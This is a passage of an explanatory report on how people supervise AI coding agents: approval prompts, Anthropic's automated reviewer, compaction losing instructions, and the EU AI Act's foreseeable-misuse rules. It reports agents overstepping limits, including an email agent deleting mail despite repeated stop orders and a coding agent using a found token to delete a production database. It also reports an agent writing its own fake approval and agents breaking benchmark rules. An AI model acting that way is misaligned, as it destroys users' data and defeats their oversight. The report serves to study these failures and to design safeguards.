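Anthropic designed the comparison and sells auto mode, which did better in it. Auto mode lets the agent work longer without a person, and Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it submit about 25% more proposed code changes, so the company had a commercial reason to want this result. That doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, but other researchers should repeat the study, preferably with commands that Anthropic didn't choose.

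The testers weren't working on their own projects either. In a temporary environment, they had much less to lose, and so less reason to stop, than a programmer who sees a command that would delete her last month of work. They might also reasonably have assumed that the researchers wouldn't let anything bad happen. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. It's hard to say which effect was larger.

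Each tester saw only one planted command. With over a thousand testers, the 13.6% average is fairly precise, since chance alone would move it by only about two points in either direction. But we can't tell from one command per person whether a small group of careful people would catch nearly every dangerous command, or whether everyone would catch about one in seven. A company could give the approvals to its careful people in the first case, but would have nobody suitable in the second.

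People can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones.

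That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, but the tasks were very different. Yan's participants read a plain-language description of each action and took an average of 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, so they had little time to get tired. Most of the unrequested actions were also mild. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might have welcomed. Still, Yan's result suggests that people are capable of checking an agent's requests.

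### A second model reads the requests

Anthropic responded with auto mode, which has an automated reviewer handle approvals. It first released auto mode as a trial, then made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Auto mode has since become the default on every plan for people who use Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

The reviewer is a separate model. According to Anthropic, it receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. A quick check flags anything doubtful, and a slower one then reasons about the flagged actions.

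Suppose the pharmacy's programmer asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated versions of the code on her own computer. The agent prepares to delete branches from the company's server, where her colleagues are still using them. The reviewer should block this, because her request was vague and the deletion would be hard to reverse. The agent then has to find a safer way or ask her. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, she starts getting approval prompts again.

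Auto mode also ignores any allow rule as broad as the one for Python, because such rules would let the commands most able to cause damage bypass the reviewer. The rule stays in her settings file and applies again when she switches to another mode.

In early tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Anthropic's later experiment suggests that few people are that careful. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed many more unsafe actions than Anthropic had reported for everyday use.

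In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that an automated reviewer is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm.

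OpenAI had released its own reviewer, Auto-review, in April. Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks they can reach. Auto-review checks only the actions that would go outside the sandbox. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted a user in manual mode. Auto-review rejected seven of those. Codex found a safer alternative for four and asked the user about the other three.

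Someone who gets three questions instead of 720 has more time to read them, but may still say yes. In another part of Yan's study, a model handled routine actions and referred the doubtful ones to 44 participants. It referred all seven of the unrequested actions, and the participants approved 46% of them. An automated reviewer that refers doubtful actions to a person can still fail because of that person's habits. Claude Code's reviewer usually blocks an action first, so a distracted user is less likely to approve it.

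### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in actual use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then scored each session from 0 to 10 for how much harm the agent had done, and separately for how clearly the user had asked for it. A score of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. (The next section covers a real case of this kind, the PocketOS deletion.)

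Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These are shares of sessions that already looked suspicious, so they don't mean that 6.3% of ordinary sessions end in serious harm. But they come from people working on real projects, so they usefully add to the experiment.

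The main difficulty is that users chose their own mode, and some choose manual checks for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews published by Anthropic, quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who leaves auto mode when he works on live systems and checks each action by hand. Anthropic recommends this for high-stakes changes. If many users do the same, manual sessions will include more chances to damage a live database, and could have more serious accidents even if manual review works better.

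Anthropic would need to compare similar tasks in both modes, or assign the modes at random, to settle this. For now, the production data only modestly supports the experiment's findings.

### Approval habits with other agents

Other researchers have found much the same habits without relying on Anthropic's data. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 people who write software with coding agents. Most used several, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Codex. Of those surveyed, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

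Among programmers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. Reviewing the finished code doesn't replace reading the approval requests, because a command can copy a password or delete a backup without changing the code.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and for how long people had used agents. They had suspected that heavy users both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers who worked on systems where a failure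 could cause physical or other serious harm also reported more unchecked approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. The survey can't show whether inspecting diffs caused this, because developers who were already careful may have been more likely to inspect them.

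*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests and let them choose more than one answer. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

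Almost half said they read carefully, which is striking given how little Anthropic's testers caught. The two groups were different, so some of the survey respondents may be more careful than the testers. But people are poor judges of their own attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes on purpose. They readily noticed mistakes that caused a visible failure, but often missed the others and remained highly confident.

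Both surveys relied on volunteers, and Wu and colleagues discarded almost two thirds of their 583 responses, including some from bots and many that people had completed too fast. The percentages are therefore rough, but they are still useful because they cover agents from several companies and come from researchers who weren't selling a replacement for approval prompts.

### Careless users or a badly designed safeguard?

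Some evidence supports blaming the users. Anthropic put the word "dangerously" in the name of the option that skips permission checks, and people use it anyway. Wu and colleagues found that how much freedom people gave an agent depended much more on the person than on the type of work, which suggests that personal habits matter. A user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues called his or her own lack of checking "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

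But fewer approvals don't always mean less supervision. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this share grows with experience, according to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study. Wu and colleagues add that experienced users in that study also interrupted the agent more often. Someone who watches the agent and stops it when it goes wrong may be supervising it better than someone who clicks "yes" to everything.

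The prompts themselves are often uninformative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user the least information of any common format. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what is in the script, so even a user who reads the whole prompt has to guess what the script does.

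Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. The user's review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run automatically, and in 31 the prompt hadn't explained enough (some reports fell into both groups). The harness was a factor in 218 reports and the model in 168. Careless approval was rarely the only factor in these reports, but the counts don't measure how common each cause is in general, because people are more likely to report dramatic accidents than minor ones.

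Anthropic's experiment is also evidence against blaming the users. About six in seven testers approved the dangerous command even though they were looking at an approval prompt, and when that many people fail at a task, the task is probably the problem. On these figures, the prompts would have stopped only about 14 of 100 dangerous commands, so a typical user who turns them off may lose less protection than it seems, though a careful user would lose much more.

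NHTSA's argument about Autopilot, that a company should design for inattention it can predict, also applies to approval prompts. But a programmer who gives an agent access to customer records without checking what it does is still responsible for putting those customers at risk, even if the prompts were badly worded.

Like the nurse's copied wristband, approving a prompt without reading it leaves a misleading record. If something goes wrong, the programmer's manager will see that she approved the command and may conclude that she reviewed it. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

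A better design would ask fewer questions and make them easier to answer. Letting users write their own rules in advance sounds like a good way to do this, but it did badly in Yan's study. A third group of 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They received fewer prompts than the people who decided on everything, but blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6%. (Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the groups weren't fully comparable.)

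Sandboxes have been better at reducing the number of approval prompts. Anthropic has reported 84% fewer prompts when Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox without asking. But the limits have to suit the work, because users will turn off a sandbox too if it keeps blocking legitimate commands.

Zhong and colleagues built a system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes to files until the user accepts them. The user sees at the end which files the agent has changed, deleted or renamed, instead of approving commands one at a time. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, and users had to respond less often. In 11 other tasks with a hidden harmful side effect, the agents noticed and undid it in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three.

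The pharmacy's programmer might accept that final list without reading it, but she would have one list of named files to read instead of 50 commands. The system can't take back a password that the agent has already read and sent elsewhere, so it still shows an approval prompt before the agent opens sensitive files. She most needs to read those prompts, and she is more likely to notice one if she hasn't spent the morning approving price scripts.

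## Two agents that deleted their owners' data

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In April, another agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies. Nobody attacked either system, and both agents had instructions that should have prevented the damage. Yue believes her agent lost its instruction partway through the job, but the PocketOS agent could still quote its instructions afterwards.

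### Yue's inbox

Yue ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had spent weeks using it on a "toy inbox", where it worked well. She then gave it her real one. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was already archiving old email in some of her other accounts when she asked it to "check this inbox too". She wanted suggestions on what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

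The agent began deleting email anyway. Willison (2026) describes the screenshot that Yue posted on 23 February. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one labelled "Nuclear option" that would discard all messages from before 15 February except those on a list to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes there. Windows Central reports that the agent had deleted hundreds of emails by then.

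The screenshot shows what the agent did but not why. Yue attributed this to compaction, in which the harness replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary. She said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger it and that the summary left out her instruction. This is plausible, but she wasn't certain. When someone on X suggested that other instructions might have told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find and might have missed something: "that's the part I haven't figured out yet". Another possible cause is the job already under way, since an agent with permission to archive email in several accounts might have treated one more account the same way.

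Compaction also can't explain why the agent ignored her messages to stop, because she sent them after the deletions had started. OpenClaw's harness aborts a run when it receives certain phrases, but only if the phrase is the whole message. In version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list. The OpenClaw Newsletter (2026) announced this release on 25 February, two days after Yue's post. She had typed both phrases, so the harness had probably passed them to the model as ordinary messages. "Stop don't do anything" may still not work, and a user whose email is being deleted is unlikely to look up which phrases do.

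### How compaction can lose an instruction

With each request, the harness sends the model the record of the session so far, which has to fit in the context window. Suppose the pharmacy's manager asks an agent to go through 3,000 emails and list old supplier newsletters, but to delete nothing until she has approved the list. Every email the agent reads goes into the record. After about 500 emails, the record approaches the limit of 200,000 tokens, so the harness has a model summarise the older part. The agent then continues from the summary and the most recent text.

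| In the record before compaction | Tokens | In the record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request to list old newsletters | 15 | "Goal: clear out old supplier newsletters" |
| Her condition that the agent delete nothing without approval | 15 | Missing |
| The older emails | 155,000 | "Read 500 of 3,000 emails" |
| The agent's notes on them | 5,000 | "Found 120 newsletters to delete" |
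| The latest emails | 20,000 | Unchanged |

The summary describes the job's progress reasonably well. But a model that reads it sees a goal of clearing out newsletters and 120 of them ready to delete, so deleting them looks like the obvious next step.

According to *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, a guide by the OpenClaw maintainer VelvetShark, OpenClaw leaves roughly the last 20,000 tokens unchanged when it compacts a conversation. It also reloads certain files from disk, so a rule saved in one of those files survives. Before compacting, OpenClaw can prompt the model to save important notes, but if a large tool result fills the context window too quickly, it skips that step and compresses everything at once. VelvetShark warns that instructions given only in chat don't survive compaction, though experiments suggest that some do.

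### How often instructions survive

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created Yue's situation with a mailbox of 460 emails and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They asked the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. The harness compacted the record at 100,000 tokens, after which the agent received a scripted message to carry on, such as "Continue". The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued each with five different messages, for 100 sessions.

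The agent deleted nothing in any session before compaction, but afterwards it deleted email without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. The instruction survived compaction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted email in two of those. It deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was lost. Losing the instruction therefore made deletion much more likely, although the agent still did no harm in most of the sessions without it.

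When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 of the 100 sessions. In one, it wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation while sending the deletion command. The experiment shows that Yue's explanation could be right, but it can't confirm what happened on her computer. The 30% figure is also rough because there were only 20 different summaries.

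In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of trials, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Violations of company-specific rules rose the most, from 0% to 50%. Violations rose by only 6 percentage points for rules against things the models often refuse to do anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction thus weakened the rules a deployer had added in writing much more than the safeguards developers had trained into the models.

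Whether an agent follows the rules can depend more on the model that writes the summary than on the model that acts on it. In a smaller test, GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A deployer could weaken an agent's safeguards by choosing a cheaper model to write summaries. Chen also limited the length of the summaries, which probably raised the violation rates. Summaries kept 88% of the rules when the limit was 300 words but only 23% when it was 15.

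Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied stronger models on longer jobs. In one job, an agent had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: it couldn't copy the original, use the internet or submit work derived from the original. The summarising prompt included an instruction to keep constraints, but on average the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

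The agents that cheated in this experiment started before the first compaction, so the rules missing from the summaries can't have caused them to start. An agent already breaking a rule may also be less likely to copy it into a summary.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, which provide the best evidence about ordinary use. The summaries kept 81% of the users' 269 instructions. They lost only 6% of the instructions about what features to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers think this is because an agent can work out what it is building by rereading its files, while a restriction often exists only in the conversation. Compaction barely changed how well the two models with the largest context windows did their tasks, so a company that tests only whether its agent finishes the job could easily miss the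 lost instructions.

That 81% is far above the 17% average in Wang and colleagues' main tests. Those tests mostly used smaller models and usually placed one instruction at the start of a long conversation about other things. Summaries kept an instruction more often when it came later or the conversation was shorter. Even so, no summarising method kept more than 28.6% of 126 real instructions that people had written for coding agents.

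Storing instructions separately from the summary works much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, save any lasting instruction in a list and add the list back after compaction. This preserved more than 90% of the instructions. When Chen did something similar with rules the harness already had, adding about 47 tokens each time, violations fell to zero. Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a form of compaction that preserves system and input messages and summarises the rest. But Yue added her instruction while the job was already running, so a harness would also have to preserve users' later messages.

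### PocketOS

The PocketOS agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a first-hand account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The hosting company, Railway, published its own a few days later, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

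| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday afternoon | While working in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for tests, the agent finds that a credential doesn't match. It looks for another and uses it to delete a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. The volume holds the production database, the one customers rely on |
| About nine seconds | The whole deletion, with no request for confirmation |
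| Within ten minutes | Crane contacts Railway's chief executive on X |
| Saturday morning | People arrive to collect rental cars, and the rental companies have no record of their bookings |
| Saturday | PocketOS runs on a three-month-old copy while Crane helps customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still can't say whether it can recover the data |
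| By 30 April | Crane and Railway both say the data is back, as reported by Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* |

The two accounts agree on more than the angry tone of Crane's post might suggest.

| Question | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Which credential did the agent use? | An API token, which works like a password for software. He had created it to manage web domains, and the agent found it in an unrelated file | A long-lived token on the user's machine |
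| What did it allow? | Everything, including deleting volumes, and Railway hadn't warned him | Everything in the account. Narrower tokens existed, but the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious |
| Where were the backups? | In the same volume, so they disappeared with it | The customer's backups looked unavailable after the deletion, but Railway also kept disaster backups offsite |
| What did PocketOS get back? | A three-month-old copy, at the time he wrote | All its data |

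The accounts differ in the last row because Crane wrote before Railway had recovered the data. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about tokens. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token to one environment or one kind of operation. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single project or environment, and Railway should know what its own product offers. But he lists no ordinary token that can only manage domains, which is what Crane needed. A token limited to the production project might still have been able to delete the production volume.

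Some press reports were less careful. Mallett (2026) wrote in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Anthropic operated Cursor, but Cursor was a separate company that used Anthropic's model. The article also describes a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had waited for an answer about recovery, and his customers were already working from the old copy. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure, while Crane says the task was in staging. Railway's statement doesn't settle which account is right, but the token gave access to production either way.

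#### The rules the agent had

The agent had two sets of written rules, Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own rules for the project. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent quoted a rule against guessing and another against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the second rule's wording didn't cover deleting a storage volume, though its purpose clearly did.

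Crane calls the reply a confession. The agent could quote its rules, which is good evidence that it had them. The model composed its explanation afterwards, in answer to a question from an owner who had just lost his data, so the reply is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did. One useful detail in the reply is that the agent hadn't checked whether the volume belonged only to staging.

### Instructions and access limits

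An instruction is text that a model takes into account when choosing what to do, whereas an access limit is a check in other software that rejects forbidden requests regardless of what the model writes. If a pharmacy tells its agent never to delete customer records, the rule works only while it is in the context window, and only if the model interprets it as the pharmacy intended. If the pharmacy instead gives the agent a login that can read the database but not change it, the database will reject a deletion even if the model has lost or misunderstood the rule.

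If Yue is right, her instruction failed because it was no longer in the context window. At PocketOS the rules were in the context window, but the agent sent the deletion request anyway and Railway's server accepted it. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and VelvetShark makes the same point to OpenClaw users.

Instructions are still necessary because access limits are crude. A mail service can block all deletions, but it has no setting for "ask me first if this looks important". Instructions also work most of the time, and they worked in all 100 of Wang and colleagues' sessions before compaction. It makes sense to use instructions for matters of judgement and access limits for actions that would be hard to reverse.

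An access limit has to cover every way an agent can reach the data, though. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's official connector, which has a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, and claims this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". But the connector wouldn't have stopped the PocketOS agent from using a token it had found on disk. PocketOS would also have had to remove that token or replace it with one that had narrower permissions.

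### What each remedy would have changed

| Remedy | Yue's inbox | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Read-only access would have allowed suggestions and blocked deletions | A token that could only manage domains would have blocked the deletion |
| Delayed deletion | Yue could have restored the emails | Crane could have undone the deletion the same afternoon |
| Separate backups | She could have restored emails from the copy | A recent copy elsewhere would have spared customers most of the weekend's trouble |
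| A working stop control | It would have saved whatever the agent deleted after her first order to stop | No help, because one request did all the damage |
| Instructions kept out of the summary | Probably effective, if her explanation is right | No help, because the agent still had its rules |

Narrow credentials are the only remedy here that would have prevented both incidents, but they require someone to know in advance what access a job needs. Yue needed only suggestions about her real inbox, so read-only access would have been enough there. Her agent was also archiving email in other accounts, which required more access, so she would have had to set permissions separately for each account.

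Delayed deletion requires less of the user. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through its dashboard, but it carried out API requests immediately. An earlier customer had asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum. An employee explained that API deletions were permanent and that the 48-hour delay applied only to the dashboard. Railway extended the delay to API requests after the PocketOS incident, as Tom's Hardware reported.

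A delay before deletion can protect data even when programmers fail to read an approval prompt, as they often do. However, someone still has to notice the loss in time, and the delay covers only some kinds of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer who had erased data with a command inside the database asked Railway to restore it, as it had for PocketOS. Railway replied that the situations were very different because the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole volume through Railway's API, and Railway keeps a snapshot for such cases.

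Crane also wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't give by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name, or approval by text message or email. But an agent can type a name, and one with access to its owner's inbox, like Yue's, might be able to approve its own request by email. A message to a phone that the agent can't reach would be safer.

### Were these ordinary user errors?

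Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident. Crane had left a powerful token in a file and had no recent backup that he could restore himself. People deleted databases by accident long before AI agents existed, and Railway's API would have carried out a deletion request from a badly written script just as quickly. PocketOS could have protected itself with an independent daily backup, whatever tool its programmers used.

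Still, some of what happened is hard to blame on the users. A programmer with a credential problem in a test environment would be unlikely to search unrelated files for another token and use it to delete a storage volume, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Yue had taken the sensible precaution of testing her agent on an unimportant inbox first. But by her account, only the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, so weeks of successful tests couldn't have revealed the problem. Since Yue, an alignment director, missed it, many other users will too.

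It is harder to say how often such incidents happen. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counted 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells data protection, including a product for supervising agents, and doesn't explain in its summary of the research how it found or chose the cases. The 290 public reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues studied, described in the previous section, are also a selected group.

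Any count of public cases depends on who chooses to report them publicly. Fortune (2026) put the views of Yue's post at close to 10 million, and Leib put those of Crane's at more than 6.8 million. A company that restores a backup without publicizing the incident probably doesn't appear in any count, so the true number of incidents is likely to be much higher than 188.

The 188 cases show that Yue and Crane weren't the only people this has happened to. We can't tell from them whether agents destroy data more often than people do, because nobody has counted the jobs that agents finished without harm or the accidents that people cause in similar work. Hosting companies could help. Railway, for example, could count how often customers use the new 48-hour window to undo a deletion, and compare requests from its agent connector with those from its dashboard.

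## What developers can anticipate and what the law expects

Many workarounds look predictable in hindsight. A nurse who can't scan a patient's wristband will look for something else to scan, and a programmer who has approved 50 commands will probably approve the next one. Steven Alter, whose theory of workarounds came up in the section on hospitals, has also proposed a way to predict them before a product goes into use. EU law requires some companies to predict workarounds, but much of that law doesn't apply yet, and it is often unclear whether the duty falls on the developer or the deployer.

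### Alter's procedure

Designers usually describe the ideal way to do a job and assume that people will work that way. Alter's *A Workaround Design System for Anticipating, Designing, and/or Preventing Workarounds* (2015) adds a second exercise, in which they work out what people will do when the ideal process doesn't fit. It has six steps:

1. Name the job, for example "answering customer queries".
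2. Describe it on one page: the customers, what they receive, the activities, the people who carry them out, and the information and technology they use.
3. List the obstacles those people may meet.
4. List the workarounds they might plausibly try for each obstacle.
5. Evaluate each workaround.
6. Change the design if necessary.

Alter offers checklists for the third and fourth steps. The one for obstacles includes built-in delays, excessive interruptions and unnecessary authorisations. Another lists workarounds that researchers had found in health care, accounting and the car industry. Staff share one person's password when logging in separately is too much trouble, for instance, or split a €6,000 transaction in two to stay under a €5,000 limit. (The nursing-home staff who entered one large dose as several small ones did much the same.)

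Designers evaluate a workaround by asking whether the job still gets done, whether managers are likely to notice, and how it affects the people who use it and, later, everyone else.

### A clinic's booking chatbot

In a hypothetical example, a clinic has built a chatbot on a model it rents through an API. A patient describes the problem and the chatbot finds a free appointment, but it must show the details and get confirmation before booking. The clinic added this safeguard because a wrong booking can leave one patient waiting for weeks and take a slot from another. Receptionists use the same chatbot for people who phone.

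The job here is "booking appointments". The customers are patients, who should get an appointment with the right doctor at a time they can attend. The other people involved are the receptionists, a programmer who maintains the software and a manager who monitors the number of bookings. They rely on the calendar, the model and the connector that joins the two. The table covers the other four steps.

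| Obstacle | Who meets it | Likely workaround | Effect | Design response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the details to each caller takes time | Receptionist | Presses "confirm" without reading them out | Calls are shorter, but the caller can't correct a wrong date | Text the details to the caller with a link for changes |
| The slot may go to someone else while the patient checks a diary | Patient | Confirms at once and checks later, or books two slots | Missed and duplicate appointments | Hold the slot for ten minutes |
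| A parent has to confirm four children's appointments separately | Patient | Types "yes to everything" at the start | The model may book times the parent hasn't seen | Show all four together and ask once |
| The calendar connector times out while the patient decides | Programmer | Makes the software send "yes" by itself | No patient confirms anything, but the log looks normal | Save a provisional booking, and accept confirmation only from a button on the patient's screen |
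| Some patients leave at the confirmation step | Manager | Deletes the instruction to ask from the system prompt | More bookings, and more wrong ones | Put the check in the harness, and report wrong bookings alongside the total |

The receptionist's workaround is probably the most likely. She still makes the booking, she saves time on every call, and her manager won't notice because the record shows a confirmation. The workaround harms the patient who arrives on the wrong day. The manager's change is easier to discover, since anyone with access can read the system prompt, but it affects every patient who uses the chatbot.

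Most design responses remove the obstacle that led to the workaround. If the clinic only blocked automatic replies, the connector would still time out and the programmer would need another workaround. Alter also wants designers to leave room for sensible workarounds. When the chatbot is down, a receptionist should be able to enter an appointment in the calendar herself, and the clinic can tell her beforehand what to check.

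### What the procedure misses

Alter acknowledges that nobody can anticipate every workaround, but he hopes designers will catch "a non-trivial percentage" of the plausible ones. In 2015 he also proposed software to guide them through the procedure, and named building and testing prototypes as the next step. The paper therefore gives no evidence that designers who follow the procedure predict more workarounds than designers who spend an afternoon watching people work.

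His definition of a workaround leaves a larger gap because it excludes mistakes made through inattention. The clinic's table would therefore omit a patient who presses "confirm" out of habit without reading the date. Judging by how programmers treat approval prompts, this could be the most common failure, so the clinic should add a row for it.

The procedure also depends on knowing the workplace. The clinic can watch its receptionists, but the model's developer may have thousands of customers and can't fill in a table for each. The developer could instead fill in tables for a few common types of product, such as booking systems and talking toys, and publish them for deployers to adapt.

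### What a developer can see

If its privacy agreements allow it to look, the developer can see that the clinic's system prompt no longer includes the instruction to ask for confirmation. It can also see the model requesting a booking before the patient has agreed to one. But if the programmer's script sends "yes", the developer can't tell from that word alone whether a patient typed it.

Developers learn more from usage data when they also make the harness. Anthropic built the approval prompt in Claude Code, so it can count how often users approve a request. If another company builds an agent on the same model, users approve requests in that company's software, and Anthropic would normally have no such count.

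Incident reports can fill some of these gaps, but only if someone connects the harm to the model and tells the developer. A patient given a wrong appointment will complain to the clinic, which may correct the booking without looking into the cause.

If the clinic runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer receives no requests, so it wouldn't find out about a deleted instruction or a new connector.

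In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) considers it difficult and perhaps impossible for a company with many API customers to monitor every use. Even a company with few customers may know little about how they have built the model into their products. Schnurr's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) adds the case of an agent that chooses a web service while running. The service's owner may never learn that someone's medical or hiring software depends on it.

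#### Learning from customers before release

Schnurr describes three common ways developers try out new models with real users: putting unreleased versions on public comparison sites such as LMArena, switching some users of an existing product to the new version, and giving selected business customers a "private preview". The previews come closest to testing an integration, because customers can try the model in their own field and report problems that a standard test would miss. But a customer that gets a preview is probably larger and better staffed than the clinic, so its experience may be a poor guide to what the clinic will do.

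OpenAI's guidance for deployers on log-ins, child safety and reporting bad answers is available to even its smallest customers, but publishing it doesn't let OpenAI see who has followed it. A developer that asks customers questions at sign-up, as Anthropic did when PIRG posed as a toy maker, can check the answers against their later traffic.

### "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" in the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a "provider" is an organisation that develops a model or an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The clinic is therefore both the provider and the deployer of its chatbot, and the company that trained the model is the model's provider.

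Article 3 of the Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The definition doesn't require bad intent, so it can include misuse by a receptionist in a hurry. It also covers interaction with other AI systems. If a patient's AI assistant books the appointment and answers "yes" without asking the patient, the clinic may have to treat that as foreseeable.

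The intended purpose depends on what the provider has written, including in its advertising. A clinic that promises "one message and you're booked" would struggle to argue that unconfirmed bookings were outside the chatbot's intended purpose.

Article 9 of the Act, rather than the definition itself, creates a duty. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. These systems include some safety components of regulated products, and systems for certain uses in eight areas, among them education, employment and critical infrastructure. A chatbot that sorted emergency patients by urgency would be high-risk, but one that only books appointments probably isn't.

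#### The new dates

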